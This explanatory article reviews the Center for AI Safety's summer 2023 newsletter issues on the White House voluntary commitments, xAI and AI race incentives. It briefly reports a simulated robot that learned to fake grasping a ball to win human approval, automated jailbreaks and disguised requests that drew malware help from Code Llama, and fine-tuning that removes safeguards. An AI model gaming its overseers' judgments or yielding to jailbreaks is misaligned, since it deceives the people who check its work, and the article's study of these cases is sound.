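# The AI Safety Newsletter in summer 2023: voluntary commitments, xAI and the Senate AI Insight Forums

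## What was the AI Safety Newsletter, and what did it cover in summer 2023?

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free email bulletin about artificial intelligence and its risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has published it since April 2023 for readers with no technical training. CAIS put out ten issues between 5 July and 19 September 2023. During that period, Elon Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Later that month, seven AI companies made non-binding safety pledges, the "voluntary commitments", at the White House. In September, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened his AI Insight Forums, which were closed meetings between senators and invited guests.

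### CAIS and its one-sentence statement

CAIS says in the *AI Safety Newsletter*'s podcast feed that its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. It does safety research, tries to bring more researchers into the field, and argues for safety standards. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is a machine-learning researcher who became an adviser to xAI in July 2023.

The organisation was little known to the public until 30 May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included leaders of AI companies, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and prominent academics, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

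In *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, CAIS said the statement had made extinction risk a respectable subject for public discussion and had "significantly affected the thinking" of American and British leaders. The second claim is harder to support from CAIS's examples. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". The White House press secretary spoke of mitigating AI's risks, but the remark CAIS quotes doesn't mention extinction. The president of the European Commission went further and quoted the whole statement in her State of the Union address.

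### A weekly bulletin for non-specialists

The newsletter was about seven weeks old at the time of the statement. A writer with the username Akash posted the first issue on 10 April 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. The forum's page for the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) shows a new issue in most weeks after that. Eight of the ten summer issues were posted there, all under Hendrycks's name and seven also under Aidan O'Gara's. Corin Katzke joined them for issue 16.

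Every issue opens with the line "No technical background required." CAIS directs specialists to a sister publication, the ML Safety Newsletter. It also reposts issues on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and a company called TYPE III AUDIO narrates them as a podcast. The summer's recordings are each between nine and eighteen minutes long.

The newsletter's readership that summer is uncertain. In December 2023 CAIS reported "over 7,500 subscribers" for its two newsletters together. A year later, in *AISN #45* (2024), it reported that the AI Safety Newsletter alone had tripled during 2024 to more than 24,000, which implies about 8,000 at the start of that year. So the summer 2023 issues probably went to several thousand subscribers at most. The eight issues drew only one comment in total on the Effective Altruism Forum.

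The Center for AI Safety still publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, though the pace has slowed to roughly one issue every two weeks. Issue 86 in its archive is dated 24 November 2026 and credited to Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks. Katzke left in 2025 to go to law school.

### How an issue works

A typical issue has two to four stories, each a few hundred words long, followed by a list of links with a line about each. Many paragraphs begin with a bold phrase that gives the gist, so readers can skim. CAIS will explain a paper or a Senate hearing in neutral terms and then, often in the last lines, say what should happen next. It also covers its own work, with stories in issues 17, 18 and 20 on research by its staff, fellows or affiliates.

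The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, published on 25 July, is a representative issue. Its first story covers the voluntary commitments. By the second paragraph, CAIS has called them "timely and technically well-informed" and endorsed them as a precedent for binding law. The story then mixes news with criticism of what the companies left out, and ends with further promises CAIS would like from them, such as accepting legal liability for harm.

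The rest of the issue is an essay. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, had opened the week before, and Nolan had told an interviewer that AI was having its "Oppenheimer moment". CAIS wrote about one episode from the history of the atomic bomb. Before Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller began to worry that a nuclear explosion might fuse the nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread and burn the surface of the Earth. He and Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the early leaders of the bomb project. Hans Bethe concluded from some calculations that this could not happen, and a fuller report supported his conclusion. The project set off the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945 without igniting the atmosphere.

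CAIS's argument depends on separating objective probability, which is what physics allows, from subjective probability, which is how confident a person should be given that the calculation may contain a mistake. Bethe insisted that ignition was "simply impossible", and CAIS agrees in the objective sense. To illustrate the subjective sense with invented numbers, suppose a physicist in 1945 saw a one in a thousand chance that Bethe's work rested on a bad assumption, and a one in a hundred chance that the air would burn if it did. Together these give a one in 100,000 chance of ignition, about three times the three in a million that Compton later recalled. This estimate would be the same even if the calculation, taken as correct, ruled out ignition completely.

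The essay offers uneven evidence that such doubts were reasonable. The mathematician R. W. Hamming remembered a man asking him, shortly before the test, to check some arithmetic on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hamming found no error in the arithmetic, but he could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen nuclei react, because nobody could run experiments at those energies. CAIS takes this as a sign that one of the report's authors was unsure. But in Hamming's account, the man dismissed the objection, and it was Hamming who kept worrying.

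Castle Bravo, the first test of a hydrogen bomb with dry fuel, is the better example. It exploded with three times the predicted force because of a nuclear reaction its designers had not expected, and the fallout gave dozens of people acute radiation sickness. According to CAIS, Teller designed that bomb and also co-wrote the report on atmospheric ignition, so the essay's example is of an expert from the same small group who made a serious error about the same kind of physics.

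The lesson CAIS draws for AI is that no one should take a step that could cause extinction until there is a lasting consensus that the risk is negligible or zero. It adds that scientists understand AI far less well than the physicists of 1945 understood nuclear reactions. A reader objected in the comments that this goes too far. No one can be completely certain about any empirical question, so the possibility of error alone cannot make an action reckless, and the argument has to depend on the size of the possible loss.

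The reader has a point. The essay gives no number for "negligible" and no length for the test of time, so an AI company that wanted to follow the advice could not tell when it had waited long enough. Considering the stakes partly fixes this. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing them all amounts to 23,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. A risk of that size deserves a second look even when the best available calculation puts it at zero.

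### AI in mid-2023, and some terms

Most of the summer's stories concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The model weights are the long list of numbers that stores what a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, though CAIS uses the looser phrase "open source". Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing models. Red teaming means testing a model by looking for ways it could cause harm. Watermarking means hiding a statistical pattern in a model's output so that software can recognise the text or picture as AI-made.

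The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* named OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude as leading models, and described Meta's open-weight Llama 2 as on par with the older GPT-3.5. These systems are now far behind current models. In June 2026 the *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and by September it was covering the release of GPT-6 Astra.

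### The ten issues

MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI Safety Newsletter* has outlines and first-publication dates for every episode. CAIS published weekly and skipped only two weeks.

| Issue | Date (2023) | Main stories |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5 July | Why proxy goals fail; a flurry of AI fundraising and new chatbots; inputs that make chatbots misbehave |
| 14 | 12 July | OpenAI's "Superalignment" team for controlling future superhuman AI; the launch of xAI; military AI |
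| 15 | 19 July | Chinese rules for generative AI and a US investigation of OpenAI; a forecasting tournament; xAI's plan; Llama 2 |
| 16 | 25 July | The voluntary commitments; lessons from Oppenheimer |
| 17 | 1 August | Research on jailbreaks; the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body of four AI companies; a Senate hearing |
| 18 | 8 August | Problems with training AI on human feedback; a security breach at Microsoft; philosophers on AI safety |
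| 19 | 15 August | US–China competition over chips; measuring AI agents; the economics of AI propaganda; a White House cybersecurity contest |
| 20 | 29 August | Deception by AI systems; the spread of language models; what keeps driving AI progress |
| 21 | 5 September | Google's planned rival to GPT-4; military drones; the coming UK summit; how US agencies carry out AI policy |
| "The Landscape of US AI Legislation" | 19 September | The first Insight Forum; Senate proposals; state laws on surveillance; public computing power for researchers |

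The Effective Altruism Forum copies confirm the dates of issues 17 and 21 and of the September issue. The September issue has no number on CAIS's site but appears as number 22 on the forum. The podcast catalogue lists its audio under 29 December rather than September.

Several of the research stories are about how an AI system may learn to satisfy a measurement instead of the purpose behind it, a problem Issue 13 introduced as proxy gaming. The Center for AI Safety gave the example of a social media platform whose software maximises the time people spend on the site as a rough measure of how good the content is, even though posts that enrage people also keep them there.

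The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* described a problem with training chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that people would rate highly. This rewards answers that match what the raters believe, even when they are mistaken. In an OpenAI experiment with a simulated robot, a human observer approved whenever the robot's hand seemed to have grasped a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the observer, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The newsletter added that the robot was not aware of being watched.

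Issue 17 reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and CAIS had found an automated way to produce jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to do something its makers trained it to refuse. The method worked against all the leading models. The researchers told the companies that made them before publishing, and the companies took some first steps against the attacks, but nobody had a robust defence. CAIS advised against trusting AI systems where a malicious user could exploit them.

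The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #15* covered a forecasting tournament on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put the risk at 3.9%, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. CAIS did not find the lower number reassuring, and argued that superforecasters rely largely on similar past events, of which there are almost none for AI.

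Politics took up more of the newsletter as the summer went on. In July the Center for AI Safety hoped that China and the United States, which had acted against AI companies on the same day, might "eventually coordinate" and avoid an arms race. By September it was asking whether the US government could carry out the AI policies it already had. *AI Safety Newsletter #21* summarised a study of a law and two executive orders, which found that federal agencies had verifiably met less than 40% of their requirements. Of the agencies that one order required to issue AI strategies, 88% had not done so.

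The same issue described Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. CAIS worried that a military eager for AI would make the government less willing to slow down commercial developers. This worry is related to the idea of an AI race, in which competition pushes each company or state to build and deploy AI faster than it would if the others held back. That idea recurs in much of the summer's coverage.

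The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* was the only one of the ten to keep to a single subject. It described the bills then before Congress, including proposals for labels on AI-generated content and a new federal agency for digital platforms. None of the AI bills it discussed had come to a vote.

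## How did the newsletter explain the AI race, and where did Hendrycks's role at xAI fit?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained the AI race as a problem of incentives that could affect even companies that care about safety. In issue 13, it wrote that the race was leading companies and nations to cut corners, and it referred readers to its long June 2023 paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

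The paper argues that a company that releases a product early wins customers and investors. Careful testing takes time and money, so a cautious company releases later and may lose out to a less cautious one. Knowing this, each company feels pressure to test less than it would like. Once they all do so, none has gained an advantage and everyone faces more dangerous systems.

CAIS's main AI example in the paper is Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today" when he launched an AI search engine in February 2023. Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. The paper also includes an example from outside AI, the Ford Pinto, which Ford designed in only 25 months while imports were taking its customers. The car's fuel tank could explode in a rear collision.

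### A two-company example

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Companies A and B compete for sales worth $10 billion, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, they get $5 billion each. If only one rushes, it gets $9 billion and the careful company gets $1 billion. Each company that rushes also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which costs A and B an expected $3 billion each. So if only A rushes, A gets 9 − 3 = $6 billion and B gets 1 − 3 = −$2 billion.

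| Illustration (billions of dollars) | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 5, B 5 | A −2, B 6 |
| **A rushes** | A 6, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

A does better by rushing, whether B is careful (6 instead of 5) or rushes (−1 instead of −2). The same is true of B. Both therefore rush and lose 1, although both could have made 5 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

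Rushing brings a company 4 in extra sales and costs it 3 in accident risk, so a fine of 2 on any company that rushed would be enough to make both careful. The paper calls for regulation because a rule that binds everyone lets a company be careful without losing to a rival. If the accident risk cost 5 instead of 3, each company would do better to be careful even while the other rushed, and there would be no dilemma. Much of the disagreement about the AI race is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

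CAIS argued in the paper that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. But it also pointed out that the Challenger shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor both failed when competition was weak, so ending the race would not be enough to make AI safe.

### New money and new rivals

In Issue 13, CAIS applied the argument to a few weeks of business news. Inflection AI, a 14-month-old start-up, had raised $1.3 billion and planned to buy 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Databricks, a software company, bought the two-year-old MosaicML for another $1.3 billion, and Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for Casetext, which makes AI for lawyers. Inflection's new model and ERNIE-3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many academic tests. A Shanghai laboratory reported similar results for its model, InternLM. CAIS concluded that the race "will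 not slow down by itself".

The figures were larger by September, when the Center for AI Safety reported in issue 21 that Google might train Gemini, its planned rival to GPT-4, with five times as much computing power as GPT-4. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, expected to train models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time within 18 months.

All this is good evidence that the potential rewards were large and that newcomers could catch up quickly. It is weaker evidence that competition makes companies cut back on safety, because issue 13 gives no example of a company dropping a safety test to keep up. The Center for AI Safety had come closer to giving one in April, when issue 3 discussed Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they feared that a focus on products was harming safety. Now Anthropic was moving towards products too, and was telling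 investors it would spend a billion dollars in 18 months on a model "10 times more capable" than any that existed. This shows that competition changed the company's strategy, but not that it changed its safety standards.

Two possible brakes on the race, the Frontier Model Forum and the companies' cybersecurity pledge, appeared later in July.

### One reckless release

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #20* argued that building a given kind of model gets cheaper over time, so more groups can do it, and that one company's reckless release can undo the caution of the rest. Its example was Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model that matched GPT-3.5. Anyone could now fine-tune it, or train it further on examples they chose. Meta then released Code Llama, a version for programming. Security experts who tested Code Llama found that it generally refused direct requests for malware but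 usually helped if they disguised the request. One of them thought it would be useful only to low-skill programmers.

Meta argued that openness brings scrutiny and trust. In issue 15, the Center for AI Safety accepted that Llama 2 would probably be valuable to safety researchers, but it thought malicious use was equally likely. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already criticised Meta after the weights of the first Llama leaked online.

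The supply of open-weight models kept growing. In November the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported that 01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded seven months earlier, had released Yi-34B, which outscored every other open model on a popular set of tests. CAIS warned that the scores might be inflated, since the test questions were public and could have been in the training data.

Issue 20 also includes an economic argument for adopting AI slowly, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT. They argue that a business keeps the profits from AI while other people bear much of the harm, so it will adopt AI faster than is good for society. If some harms are irreversible, it is too late to act once they appear, and a gradual start allows time to learn. This argument doesn't depend on a race, because it would apply even to a company with no competitors.

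### Did Llama 2 push OpenAI into fine-tuning?

In issue 20, CAIS suggested that Meta's release of Llama 2 had removed any safety benefit from OpenAI's caution, "perhaps spurring" OpenAI to open up its own model. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in August.

OpenAI had announced its plan to offer fine-tuning before Llama 2 came out. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI wrote that it was working on fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and expected to offer it later in the year. SiliconANGLE (2023) covered the announcement on 6 July, twelve days before Meta's release. Customers had already fine-tuned OpenAI's older models, and the company promised them priority.

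At the August launch, OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that developers had been asking for the feature since GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. A company might not admit to copying a rival, so the July date is better evidence than the stated motive. Llama 2 may still have hurried the launch, but it probably didn't prompt the plan.

CAIS's other point is more convincing. OpenAI screened its customers' training data for unsafe material, but anyone who wanted to avoid the screening could now use Llama 2. That excuse did not apply to GPT-4, because no open-weight model matched it. OpenAI still opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to some users in November, after researchers had shown that fine-tuning could remove GPT-3.5's safeguards.

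### States and armies

Governments fear losing a war rather than a market. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reported in issue 14 that the Pentagon was testing five platforms built on language models, including Scale AI's Donovan. The platforms could search military data and propose courses of action. One answered in ten minutes a request that would otherwise have taken several days. CAIS reasoned that if such tools give an army an advantage, its rivals will have to adopt them too, and armies may lose control of increasingly complex systems.

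The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #19* describes a contest over chips. In October 2022, the United States barred sales to China of AI chips above a certain performance. Nvidia designed a chip just below the limit, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent ordered $5 billion worth. Smugglers sold banned chips at about twice the list price. In August 2023, the Biden administration also banned American investment in Chinese firms developing AI, but Sequoia Capital, a large investor, had split off its Chinese business two months earlier. American companies and investors were working around their own government's attempt to slow China, which suggests that a government has trouble controlling even its own side of a race.

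In issue 15, the Center for AI Safety hoped that China and the United States would coordinate, but it had only weak evidence for this. China's new rules for generative AI covered only services open to the public, and the final text had dropped an earlier plan to regulate research and development. The American investigation of OpenAI concerned consumer protection, and neither it nor the Chinese rules limited how powerful a model a company could build.

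By issue 21, the Center for AI Safety thought coordination would become harder if AI gave armies a direct advantage. It saw some benefit in the Pentagon's interest, since officials who worked with AI developers might learn how to govern them. The Pentagon was also putting $20 million into a centre for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy.

### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, rejected the arms race comparison in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay in TIME in May 2023. The winner of an arms race comes out ahead, but Grace compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may break the ice and drown along with everybody else. This matches the case in the two-company example where an accident means a loss of 5 and even a selfish company should slow down.

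One reply is that people act on the risk they believe in. A chief executive who thinks the risk is low will race, and so will one who expects a rival to be less careful. CAIS's paper gives another reply for states, which is that leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. On those figures, the choice makes sense to anyone who thinks defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction, as wartime leaders often have.

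Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could help start one by making rivals more suspicious and cooperation harder. They accepted that competition existed, and they considered a real race dangerous too. CAIS's coverage is open to their criticism, since issue 13 presented a month of fundraising as proof of a reckless race. In its defence, CAIS was using the idea that summer to argue for regulation and coordination, not for winning the race.

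Hendrycks's remedies changed over the next three years. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote in March 2025 with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, relied on deterrence between states. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. The three authors called this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and expected it to hold every state back. It can work only if states can tell how far their rivals have got, and a false alarm might start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

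In September 2026, Hendrycks (2026) warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Competition would not explain such a risk, and a deal between rivals might not remove it.

By November 2026 Hendrycks wanted an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), he explained that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years. His proposal would let companies keep selling access to existing models and making them more secure, and would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

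Hodak's objection seems too strong for the largest runs, which need many thousands of specialised chips. Issue 19 had suggested that the government could record who owns each chip and inspect the chips from time to time. But if training gets cheaper, as issue 20 predicted, inspectors would have to watch more groups, including smaller ones, to prevent the same model from being trained.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked for a slowdown, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, linked the surge of public attention to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction. Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*,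 called his proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

A company caught in the two-company dilemma would behave this way, because it gains from a joint slowdown but loses by slowing alone. A company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same. Offering both a binding agreement and seeing which one signs would distinguish them.

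### Hendrycks and xAI

Elon Musk launched xAI on 12 July 2023, four months after incorporating it in Nevada. The company's website named Hendrycks as an adviser (Fortune, 2023). The same day, he posted that he was "excited to help advise on AI safety" (Dazed, 2023). According to TIME, he had predicted in 2021, while still a doctoral student, that Musk would return to AI in 2023.

In April, before Musk's AI company had a public name, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that a new major developer "will likely increase competitive pressures". In issue 14, published on the day xAI launched, CAIS called the company's effect on AI risk "unclear". It reasoned that another leading company might add to the pressure, but that Musk had warned about AI early and might put his resources into safety. CAIS also counted Hendrycks's appointment among the hopeful signs, and disclosed that he had no financial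 stake in xAI and had chosen a salary of $1.

The two assessments are compatible, because a company can intensify competition and still lower the overall risk if it does enough for safety. The tone softened from "will likely" to "might". Hendrycks's adviser role may have contributed to that, but CAIS also knew more about the company by July, and neither issue gives enough evidence to tell why the wording changed. There is still reason to discount the hopeful assessment a little, since it rested partly on the involvement of CAIS's own director.

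A week later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) criticized Musk's claim that the safest plan was to build a "maximally curious" AI, which would leave humanity alone because people are interesting. CAIS answered that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". It did not mention Hendrycks's role at xAI this time, or in September, when it quoted Musk's praise for the first Senate forum. It disclosed the role again in November.

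| Issue (2023) | What CAIS wrote about xAI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 14, July | Effect on AI risk "unclear" | Adviser role, $1 salary, no stake |
| 15, July | Criticism of the "maximally curious" plan | None |
| "The Landscape of US AI Legislation", September | Musk named as its chief executive; Hendrycks's place on a TIME list noted separately | None |
| November issue | First model, Grok-1; nothing published on its hazards | Adviser role |

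The missing disclosures look more like carelessness than concealment. The harshest of these stories had no disclosure, and CAIS's website links to the report *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* (Peters and Roth, 2023). Money is also an unlikely motive. VentureBeat reported at the time that CAIS got over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, the charitable foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But someone who started reading with issue 15 would not have known about Hendrycks's connection to xAI.

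It is hard to say how much influence Hendrycks had. Fortune (2024) described him as close to Musk when he took a second advisory post, at Scale AI, for $12 a year. Scale AI made Donovan, one of the military systems CAIS had raised concerns about in issue 14. In August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that CAIS's lobbying arm had co-sponsored, though he had already been calling for AI regulation for years.

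xAI's safety record gives little sign of unusual caution. Grok-1 came out four months after the launch with a promise to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but without any information about its dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company apologised after Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". It released Grok 4 the same month without a safety report, which a researcher at Anthropic called reckless. TechCrunch reported Hendrycks's response: xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. At that point the company had not published the results. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom began investigating Musk's social network, X, over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. That October Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported that a former xAI engineer had testified to New York's city council about serious risks from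 Grok and alleged that the company had wrongly dismissed him.

The record doesn't show what Hendrycks advised, or whether xAI would have done worse without him. He was still its safety adviser in April 2025, on the same $1 salary, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI. Constantin reported that at the New York panel on 18 November 2026, where Hendrycks called for a pause, the moderator said Hendrycks had advised several AI companies until hours earlier. If xAI was still one of them, his role there ended that day.

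## What did the companies promise the White House, and did they keep to it?

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises about how they would test, protect and report on their AI models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all eight, grouped under safety, security and trust.

| Group | Commitment | What the companies promised |
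|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red teaming | Test major new models, partly with outside experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias |
| Safety | 2. Information sharing | Join or set up a forum on safety standards, and work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other |
| Security | 3. Model weights | Restrict access to unreleased weights, store them securely and watch for insider threats |
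| Security | 4. Outside reports | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find flaws |
| Trust | 5. Marking content | Help users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-made, through watermarks, records of origin or both |
| Trust | 6. Public reports | Publish the abilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model |
| Trust | 7. Research on social risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children and give trust and safety teams more power |
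| Trust | 8. Social benefits | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help train students and workers |

The promises that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant better than models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day a new model comes out. If it refers to July 2023, these promises now cover almost every large model, because nearly all of them beat GPT-4. If it refers to the release date, a company could skip the tests on a powerful new model as long as a rival had already released a stronger one.

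On 12 September the White House announced that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. It also changed which models the commitments covered, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The new wording covered any model more powerful than the best one its maker had produced. This made the pledges meaningful for companies behind the frontier, which might never have had a model covered by the July wording. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

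The companies said they intended the pledges to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". CAIS quoted this sentence from OpenAI's announcement in issue 16, but OpenAI was reprinting the White House text, so it applies to all the signatories.

### How accurate was the newsletter?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) welcomed the pledges as a precedent for binding law. It liked the third one in particular, reasoning that if rivals cannot steal a leading company's secrets, the company feels less pressure from the AI race and has more time to make its models safe.

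The newsletter also pointed out four gaps. The companies promised to look for dangers, but not to take any specific action if they found one. They set no "red line", a dangerous capability that would stop them from releasing a model. They did not agree to disclose their training data, which probably contained a lot of copyrighted material. And they remained free to publish their models' weights, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days earlier.

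CAIS was right about all four. The first two matter most for catastrophic risk. If a red team found that a new model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, the company would have to report on its tests, except for details too dangerous to publish. It could then release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

CAIS was less accurate about which models the pledges covered. It wrote that they applied only to future frontier models, but the scope clause limits only the commitments that mention particular models. Five of the eight do, namely those on red teaming, model weights, outside reports, marking content and public reports. The other three, to share information, study social risks and support education, have no such limit, so they applied from the first day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine simplified the clause in the same way in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance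 Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

The other mistake is more serious. CAIS told readers that the companies would watermark AI output so that people could distinguish it from "text written by humans" and from real images and videos, but the fifth commitment covers only audio and visual content. CAIS may have relied on the White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which is worded more loosely and refers to letting users know "when content is AI generated".

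Text was the main product of most of these companies, and the newsletter had presented the pledge as a defence against scams and propaganda. The newsletter mentioned one method that might work for text, a publicly searchable database of everything a company's models produce. No company had promised to do this for text. A week later the Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was so often wrong.

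### Reactions from other groups

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was warmer about the pledges in a separate statement, *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, than in its newsletter. In the statement, CAIS strongly supported the pledges and said companies could improve oversight "while remaining competitive". That fits CAIS's argument about the AI race only if each company trusts its rivals to keep their promises. CAIS also hoped that "binding and detailed commitments" would follow.

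Researchers at other organisations noticed many of the same gaps. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien asked how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model. The companies had not promised to show the results to senior staff, or to let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one. They also noted that the watermarking pledge did not cover text. Ee and O'Brien weren't sure whether the pledges would lead to regulation or hinder it.

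*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) collects comments from staff at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Paul Scharre objected to the fact sheet's line that companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". He called it "a gaping hole", since anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. An uncensored version of a Llama 2 model had taken one day to appear online.

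Scharre's colleague Tim Fist thought the pledges were meaningful because the seven companies included most of those able to build frontier models. But he wanted a way for companies to prove they had done enough, especially on security. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was the least impressed. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), its deputy director called for enforceable rules from Congress and federal regulators.

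Breaking a pledge could still have legal consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and had treated some broken public promises as deceptive. A specific promise, such as publishing a safety report, is easier to enforce than a vague one, such as "advancing privacy", because it would be hard to show that a company had done nothing to advance privacy.

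### Two early tests

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement. They planned to fund safety research, identify good practices and work with governments and academics. The Center for AI Safety called the Forum the "realization" of the companies' promise to join or set up a forum, and hoped it would counteract the AI race by getting rivals to share information about risks.

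That promise was easy to keep because the White House text gives a framework from NIST, the government's standards agency, as an example of a forum, so companies did not need to set up a new one. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, but Inflection had not joined by the end of that year. By then all sixteen signatories belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which Wang and colleagues counted as joining a forum. They found evidence for only seven companies that their forum shared information about risks.

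Microsoft promised in July to protect model weights. Less than a month later, the Center for AI Safety reported that Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read hundreds of thousands of US government emails, including some from the commerce secretary's account. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's servers, and the center concluded that Microsoft would have to improve its security.

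The breach did not violate the pledge, because the hackers took emails rather than model weights and got in before the companies made their promises. It is still relevant, because a company that fails to protect a key to government email may also fail to protect model weights.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The first broad check came a year after the pledges, when Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reports and public reporting.

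Wang and colleagues then checked more systematically. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all sixteen companies. A company got a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes; leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team discussed the rest.

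The commitment on model weights, for example, had three scoring criteria: whether a company described how it secured its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. Anthropic met the first two, so it scored 67% on that commitment.

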